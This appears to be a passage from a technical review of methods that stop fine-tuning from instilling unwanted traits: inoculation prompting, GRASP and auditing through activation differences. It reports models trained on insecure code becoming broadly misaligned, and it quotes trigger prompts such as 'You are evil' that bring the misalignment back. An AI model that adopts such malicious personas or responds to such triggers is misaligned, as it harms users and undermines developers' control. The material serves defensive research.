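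An example shows how much the instruction can matter. Suppose a model gives brief answers 10% of the time, and 90% of the training answers are brief. To match them, training has to raise the odds of a brief answer from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. If an instruction to be brief already raises the rate to 80%, or odds of 4:1, training has to multiply the odds by only 2.25. If that change carries over fully to prompts without the instruction, the model will give brief answers 20% of the time instead of 90%.

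Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief, using half of 3,372 instructions for training and half for evaluation. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model learned almost as much playfulness as it would have without that request, but almost none of the brevity. A prompt's effect on the model before training predicted how well it would keep the model from learning the trait it asked for.

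Wichers and colleagues observed that some of their prompts reduced a trait below its original level, which they call overinoculation. In the calculation above, an instruction that makes 98% of answers brief gives odds of 49 to 1, so training on answers that are 90% brief would lower the odds to 9 to 1. Without the instruction, the rate of brief answers would then fall from 10% to about 2%. A developer who wants to keep a trait at its original level therefore needs a prompt that produces the trait about as often as it appears in the training data.

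An inoculated model may still have learned the unwanted behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The models showed no emergent misalignment when given no system prompt or one asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. But the prompt "You are evil" brought the misalignment back fairly easily. "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" also produced some of it, so even a well-meaning user could trigger it. The training had mostly limited the association to certain contexts.

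Another objection is that some prompts do not produce the unwanted trait. If a prompt barely changes the starting model's behavior, training still has to put nearly all of the trait into the weights. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that the usual inoculation prompts for emergent misalignment often failed to produce it, possibly because the model refused harmful instructions. The researchers tried ten rewordings, and the best told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". They also included traits that are hard to produce with any prompt and, as they expected, inoculation prompts were weak for these. The same problem may explain why Bhalla and colleagues could not restore refusals this way.

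### GRASP

All the methods described so far require someone to identify the unwanted concept. GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns) instead searches for it in the weights of a model that has already gone through the training once. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues base GRASP on a causal account of where the unwanted association comes from.

In their account, the way people build a dataset is a confounder, a common cause of two things that makes them occur together. The insecure-code dataset came from instructions to write subtle, hidden vulnerabilities. Those instructions determined the task (writing vulnerable code) and also gave every example the same malicious persona. A model's answer to any prompt can be written as an average over personas *p*:

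P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, p) P(p|x)

Fine-tuning makes the malicious persona more likely on every prompt, including those unrelated to code. If its probability rises from near zero to 5%, and the persona gives harmful answers 80% of the time, about 4% of all answers will be harmful. This account would explain why Betley and colleagues' educational dataset, which paired the same code with a harmless purpose, did not cause broad misalignment.

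GRASP depends on three assumptions about the gradients from individual training examples:

- The persona pushes each weight matrix in the same direction in every example, and only the size of the push varies.
- The task is complex, so its pushes are spread over many directions.
- The persona's push is much larger than the task's, because the original model did not expect the two to go together.

If these hold, the persona should account for the largest single pattern in the weight change. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns u vᵀ, where *v* determines which inputs the pattern responds to and *u* determines what it adds to the output. Let *a* be the persona's average push, *t* the size of the task's average push, and *r* the number of directions over which the task is spread. With enough data, the match between the largest pattern and the persona's pattern is at least:

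1 − 2t / (a√r)

A value of 1 is a perfect match. If the persona's push is five times as strong as the task's and the task is spread over 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9. The guaranteed minimum falls to 0.5 if the two pushes are equally strong, and there is no guaranteed minimum if the task's push is twice as strong as the persona's.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way with LoRA.
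2. In each weight matrix that changed, find the largest pattern u vᵀ in the change.
3. Discard the fine-tuned weights and start again from the original model.
4. Fine-tune again, removing this pattern from the gradient *g* at every step: g ← g − (uᵀ g v) u vᵀ.

The correction applies only to changes in the weights. It leaves in place anything the original model had already stored along the pattern, so the model can still represent malicious intent and use that concept where relevant. CAFT removes the concept from the activations, while GRASP is meant to stop the model from relying on it more than before.

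### Three tests of GRASP

Besides insecure code, the team fine-tuned a small model on 7,049 conversations containing subtly bad medical advice, and on 3,407 Reddit posts about personal finance. They made 70% of the posts right-leaning and the rest neutral, then asked the model about subjects such as healthcare and gun control. They scored right-leaning answers as 1, left-leaning answers as 0, and neutral or mixed answers as 0.5.

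| Test | Unwanted effect, ordinary fine-tuning | Unwanted effect, GRASP | Task score, ordinary fine-tuning | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (32B model) | 4.0% misaligned | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice (1.5B model) | 2.7% misaligned | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Financial posts (1.5B model) | +0.137 shift to the right | +0.061 | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

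In the insecure-code test, GRASP's task score was 92.3%, which is 98% of the ordinary fine-tuned model's 93.9%. This took three passes through the data after the initial fine-tuning, while the ordinary model had about two. After two passes, GRASP scored 86.2%, between the two versions of CAFT. The original model already wrote vulnerable code on 39.9% of the prompts, so after two passes GRASP kept 86% of the increase from ordinary fine-tuning, and after three it kept 97%. Misalignment was 0.0% both times, lower than with either version of CAFT.

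The results of the other two tests are less clear. On medical advice, the task score measures how closely the model follows the instruction to give subtly bad advice. Ablating GRASP's direction from the activations during training, as CAFT would, gave a higher task score of 2.85 but left 1.3% of answers misaligned, so neither method was better on both measures. In the financial test, the model trained with GRASP gave more substantial advice than the one trained with ordinary fine-tuning, but every version trained on the posts gave worse advice than the original model, which scored 1.69.

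Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that the largest pattern must represent the persona, because removing it eliminated misalignment while the model still learned the task. Their comparison weakens this argument. When they instead blocked a direction found from labelled answers, misalignment fell to 0.6% after one pass but rose to 3.3% after two, apparently because the model had learned to represent the persona along other directions. It might likewise have learned the task along other directions, in which case a high task score would not show that the largest pattern was unrelated to the task.

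Running GRASP on ordinary data, such as secure code, would be a useful control. If it finds an equally dominant pattern there, that pattern may represent something as harmless as replying without commentary. The main practical risk is that GRASP could suppress a property the developer wants, such as a polite tone for customer service, because it is the most consistent new property in the dataset. Someone still has to examine the pattern before removing it. The version tested also removes only one pattern per weight matrix, so it could miss a second, weaker association.

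### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Must someone name the concept first? | What it removes | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token filtering | Yes | Training text that expresses the concept | Usually small |
| Reward shaping | Yes | The reward for the concept | Usually small, but grows with λ |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Yes, by choosing directions | The concept itself, during training | Insecure-code score of 84.8–87.3%, against 93.9% |
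| Preventative steering | Yes, with a vector | The need to learn more of the concept | Preserves abilities better than steering the finished model, but may affect refusals |
| Inoculation prompting | Yes, in words | New reliance outside contexts like the training prompt | Kept almost all of the wanted playfulness in a small test |
| GRASP | No, but someone should inspect the pattern | New reliance on the largest shared pattern | Insecure-code score of 92.3% after three passes and 86.2% after two |

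If the concept appears in particular words or examples, filtering is the simplest method and the easiest to check. For broader habits in preference data, reward shaping has the best evidence, because Bhalla and colleagues tested it on a realistic dataset and on models with up to 70 billion parameters. Inoculation prompting suits developers who can't change a model's activations or gradients, if the prompt produces the trait before training. GRASP requires an extra training run, so it is mainly useful when a developer suspects a problem in a dataset but doesn't know what it is. These recommendations are tentative because no study has compared all six methods on the same data.

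### Reading the traces of fine-tuning

After training, researchers can compare the model's activations with those of the original. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that this could reveal the subject of the fine-tuning even on unrelated text. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, needs no access to the fine-tuning data:

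1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text.
2. At a middle layer, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on each of the first five tokens, and average over the samples.
3. Translate each average difference into the words it makes more likely.
4. Add the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations and read what the model writes.

Training on lists of numbers had taught one model to like cats. Its difference translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty", and steering with it turned a joke about a barista into text about cats.

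To test the method without relying on their own judgement, the team gave its results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what each of 33 models had learned. With five questions to each model, the agent identified at least the broad subject for 91% of them. An agent that could only talk to the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The success rates for detailed descriptions were 30% for the agent with the results and 1% for the agent without them.

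The team suspected overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. When they replaced each fine-tuned model's activations along the difference with the original model's, all three models tested did worse on the fine-tuning data. Two of them also did better on ordinary text, as expected from overfitting.

Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. Adding one ordinary sample for every ten fine-tuning samples made a clear difference, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. The models also learned the false facts less well, but in two of the three this decline was much smaller than the loss of readable traces. A model can therefore learn most of its fine-tuning data and still have few traces that this check can detect. Broad training for chat left few traces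 or none, so the method is weakest on the kind of training that commercial models go through. CAFT did little to remove the traces, so a model can also keep a trace after an intervention against a particular concept.

### Why a clean result may be misleading

If a developer removes sycophancy from a dataset, trains a model, and finds no increase along the sycophancy vector, that is good evidence about sycophancy as the vector measures it, but little evidence about anything else. OpenAI could count uses of the word "goblin" only after someone had asked to include it in a check. An audit with 814 clusters is much broader, but it can find only concepts that its autoencoder represents, and a rare association may affect too few examples to rank highly.

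A test can also check for the right behavior but miss it because the test conditions are wrong. For example, Tan and colleagues' inoculated models would pass a test that used only ordinary system prompts. Developers should at least repeat each test with prompts that resemble the training data, including harmless ones such as a request for secure code.

A developer can estimate how much a check misses by having one team plant associations in a dataset and another team, which doesn't know what they are, look for them. If the second team finds 12 out of 20, the check misses about 40% of associations like the planted ones. Minder and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which the agent did not know what the models had learned. But people can plant only associations they have thought of, and narrow associations leave unusually clear traces, so the miss rate for associations that arise by accident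 in broad training could be much higher.
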